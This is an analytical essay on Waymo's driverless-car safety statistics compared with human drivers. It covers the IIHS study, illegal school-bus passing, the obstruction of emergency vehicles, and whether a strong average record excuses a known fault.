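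For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo, a 95% reduction with a range of about 85% to 99%. Two fatal crashes happened in this period, so they are probably two of the three. Among human drivers, serious injuries far outnumber deaths. Three crashes are too few to show that Waymo's worst crashes are unusually deadly, but they are a good reason to count deaths separately once Waymo has driven enough miles.

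Front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of the remaining injury crashes, nearly half. Waymo's figures include nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, and 19 secondary crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 30. Neither reduction is statistically significant.

Waymo's staff have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. After 7.1 million miles, they found 55% fewer police-reported crashes. After 56.7 million, they found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Peer review checks the method but doesn't make the studies independent of Waymo. Other researchers can recheck the crash counts, because Waymo lists the federal report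 number of each crash, but they have to take the mileage on trust.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared liability claims, which depend partly on who was responsible. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's current figures | 271.3 million | Drivers in the same areas, adjusted for unreported injuries | 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo |
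| Waymo's 2025 journal article | 56.7 million | Drivers in the same areas, adjusted for unreported injuries | 79% fewer injury crashes | Waymo staff |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Insured human-driven cars | 92% fewer injury claims | Swiss Re and Waymo |
| Insurance institute study | 50 million | All drivers in the same urban areas | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety |

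### The insurance institute's study

The last of these studies, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, paid for the work, and the paper has been submitted to a journal. The comparison was difficult mainly because robotaxi companies had to report very small bumps, which most drivers never report to the police.

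The three researchers began with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They excluded those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual driving, along with two that lacked a usable description, which left 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo.

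Those 64 crashes in 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

Deciding whether a reasonable person would report a crash is subjective, so the researchers may have misclassified some. They rejected 308 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. About 139 of those rejections, or 45%, would have to be wrong to erase the difference from human drivers. Federal records mention some police involvement in 16% of all the crashes the researchers rejected. Adding back the same share of Waymo's rejected crashes would bring its total to about 113 and still leave its crash rate 44% below the human rate. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but misclassification alone is unlikely to explain it.

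The results by crash type are less certain.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 9% | 2–37% |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 60% | 35–103% |
| Side impacts and angled crashes | 23 | 39% | 26–59% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 24% | 3–169% |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 119% | 38–369% |

The first two rows support the view that Waymo's cars seldom run into others but cannot always avoid being hit. The last two rows are too uncertain to show whether the cars were safer or more dangerous around pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's later figures cover five times the mileage and are more informative on this point. They include nine cyclist injury crashes, where 65 were expected.

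The study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

The institute does not depend on Waymo for funding, but it does rely on the company's data. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company published suitable mileage. They warn that reading every crash description by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow, and ask for compulsory mileage reports by month and place. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

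### Which streets and which drivers

The percentage reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's own rate is fairly similar from city to city, between 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate it uses varies far more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This variation is the main reason Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

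Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for the San Francisco urban area, about a fifth of the human rate Waymo uses. Waymo's rate includes an estimate of crashes that drivers never reported, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. The institute's area includes Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo's current crash rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than its own human benchmark, but would be only 47% lower than the institute's. Waymo's weighting is fairer because dense districts have more crashes per mile, but the 90% figure probably depends heavily on it.

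The correction for unreported injuries matters less. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

Neither Waymo nor the institute adjusts for time of day. In the institute's study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo.

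Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because their crashes involve fewer people who could be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. In the institute's sample, someone was hurt or may have been hurt in 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo, but in only six of the 31 with an empty one. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as those with occupied cars, the study would have found a reduction in injury crashes of about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo replies that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, and airbags work whether or not anyone is aboard. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain most of the benefit.

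Empty miles also reduce the safety benefit per trip if a robotaxi replaces someone's own car. Suppose the robotaxi drives two miles in total for every mile with a passenger. Its injury-crash rate per mile is 18% of the human rate, so its rate per passenger trip is about 36% of the human rate, a reduction of 64% instead of 82%. Human taxi drivers also drive empty miles, so this effect is smaller when a robotaxi replaces a taxi.

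Critics also object to comparing Waymo with average drivers, some of whom are impaired or have old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that such a comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. In the insurance data, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than cars from 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment. But no similar data exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

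In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a large vehicle and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But the model starts from the car's own speed, and a careful driver who saw children and parked cars outside a school might already have slowed below 17 mph.

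### The record of Tesla and other companies

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Its best-known safety figures cover a different product, a Level 2 system that the customer must supervise. In late 2025, Tesla claimed that cars using this system travelled about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average US driver. That figure reflects the combined performance of the software and an attentive owner, so it doesn't show how often the software would crash unsupervised.

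The federal reports do not fill the gap. Companies must report minor crashes for automated driving systems but not for Level 2 systems, so the two counts are not comparable. NHTSA also acknowledges that companies have sometimes put a system in the wrong category. In its early robotaxi reports, Tesla withheld the crash descriptions as confidential, so researchers could not apply the institute's method, which depends on reading them.

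By early 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin, and outside observers estimated its mileage at around 800,000. If 22% of the crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the institute's sample, there would be about three, or 3.8 per million miles, which is close to the human rate. But with only three crashes, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8 to 11 per million. Employees were also aboard during most of these miles and may have prevented other crashes. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether Tesla's system is safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

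Other companies' records are no more conclusive. Teoh and colleagues found 50 possibly police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox between 2021 and 2024, but had no mileage data to calculate crash rates. They judged that Cruise's cars were, or may have been, the main contributor to nine of their 41 driverless crashes, compared with ten of 64 for Waymo's cars. This suggests that Cruise's cars drove somewhat worse, although most of their crashes were in San Francisco and nearly half of Waymo's were in Phoenix. A regulator should not assume that Waymo's low crash rate applies to another company's cars.

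### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The Austin school district then reported 19 cases since August in which Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses. The cars had hit nobody, so the crash-reporting order did not apply. The district knew about the cases because its buses carry cameras.

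Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The district said that five of the 19 cases came in November, after Waymo had told it about software changes, and it recorded more cases after the recall. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but the company declined.

A later case had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a query to a remote worker about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Updating the detector would not have prevented this, because the car had already detected a possible problem. The company also needed to reconsider whether a remote worker should be able to release a car from beside a school bus.

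Earlier trials could have found the original fault. A developer can hire a school bus, park it on a closed track and vary the direction of approach, the light and the moment the stop sign swings out. The hazard was foreseeable, because school buses are common and their rules are written down. Waymo may well have run such tests, but the failures in Austin show that they did not cover enough of the situations there.

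The operating envelope was also too wide once the fault was known. Waymo could have excluded streets with bus stops during school runs until it had good evidence that the repair worked. The crash rate was the wrong measure because a car can illegally pass a thousand buses without hitting a child, so the fault would not appear in its crash record until it hit one.

A developer needs to count its vehicles' encounters with stopped school buses to judge whether the repair worked. Suppose a city's fleet meets 50 stopped buses a day. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet now illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 60 school days. A July without violations would provide almost no evidence, because few school buses run in summer.

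An official in Austin argued that human drivers learn faster than Waymo's cars, since 98% of drivers cited once for passing a bus were not cited again. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet covers far more miles than one driver and so has many more chances to repeat an offence, and because many drivers pass buses without being caught. But the fleet's cars share their software, so Waymo could in principle correct all of them after the first case, and the complaint that it took several attempts is reasonable.

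### Getting in the way of emergency crews

In July 2026, NHTSA described a pattern of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders. In some cases, a car stops in front of an ambulance or fire engine and cannot find a way to move aside. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin and that such delays rarely appear in federal crash data.

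A robotaxi that delays an ambulance can cause severe harm without a collision. When someone's heart stops and nobody gives help, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% each minute. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by two minutes and the patient dies, no database records a robotaxi crash, and it would be very hard to prove that the delay caused the death.

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had counted 55 cases that year in which driverless cars from Cruise and Waymo got in its way. The problem was well known, so developers could have staged many of these cases on a test track, with sirens, flares, hoses across the road and a police officer directing traffic by hand. Track tests would still miss some cases, because each emergency scene is different and crews improvise. Supervised driving would also miss some, because safety drivers normally take over when they hear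 a siren.

Emergency scenes can occur anywhere, so a map can't exclude them in advance, and the operator has to change the envelope within minutes. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can send a company the boundaries of an incident, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This should help at a large fire that lasts for hours, but it will help less when an ambulance meets a stopped car on a narrow street and the crew has no time to draw a boundary. In that case, the car has to move correctly by itself or a remote worker has to respond very quickly.

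Regulators could measure both problems better by requiring companies to report each illegal pass of a school bus and the number of minutes their cars delay an emergency vehicle. Companies would have some trouble detecting every case, especially when a car's software does not register a mistake. Bus cameras and fire department records could be used to check the reports.

### Can a good average excuse a known fault?

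Supporters of expansion say the cars have already prevented injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. It also cites RAND Corporation modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive.

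This is a strong argument against a general ban. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, probably tens of millions of times a year in the United States. If a city stopped all its robotaxis after one alarming video, many of the passengers would travel in cars that crash more often.

A good overall safety record does little to justify leaving a particular fault unfixed. Phil Koopman told Infobae that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. A company that knows its cars pass stopped school buses can act on that fault whatever its overall record. Under US recall law, a carmaker with an excellent overall record still has to repair a model with faulty brakes. The people who bear the risk may also differ from those who benefit, as in road trials.

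The two views conflict in practice only if correcting the fault means giving up much of the benefit. The pause Austin requested gives a rough idea of how much would be lost. Waymo's cars drove about 5.3 million miles there between April and June 2026. If a fifth of that driving takes place while school buses are running, a pause during those hours would remove about 2.1 million miles of robotaxi driving over a 180-day school year. Waymo's figures imply about six more injury crashes a year if human drivers covered the same distance, or about two if half the robotaxi miles carried no passengers and did not need replacing.

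A city could reasonably decide that the pause was not worth six extra injury crashes, even if most of them were minor. But Waymo could have kept the service running and routed its cars away from streets with bus stops during the school run, or made every car wait behind a stopped school bus until the bus moved off. Either measure would have affected far fewer miles than a pause.
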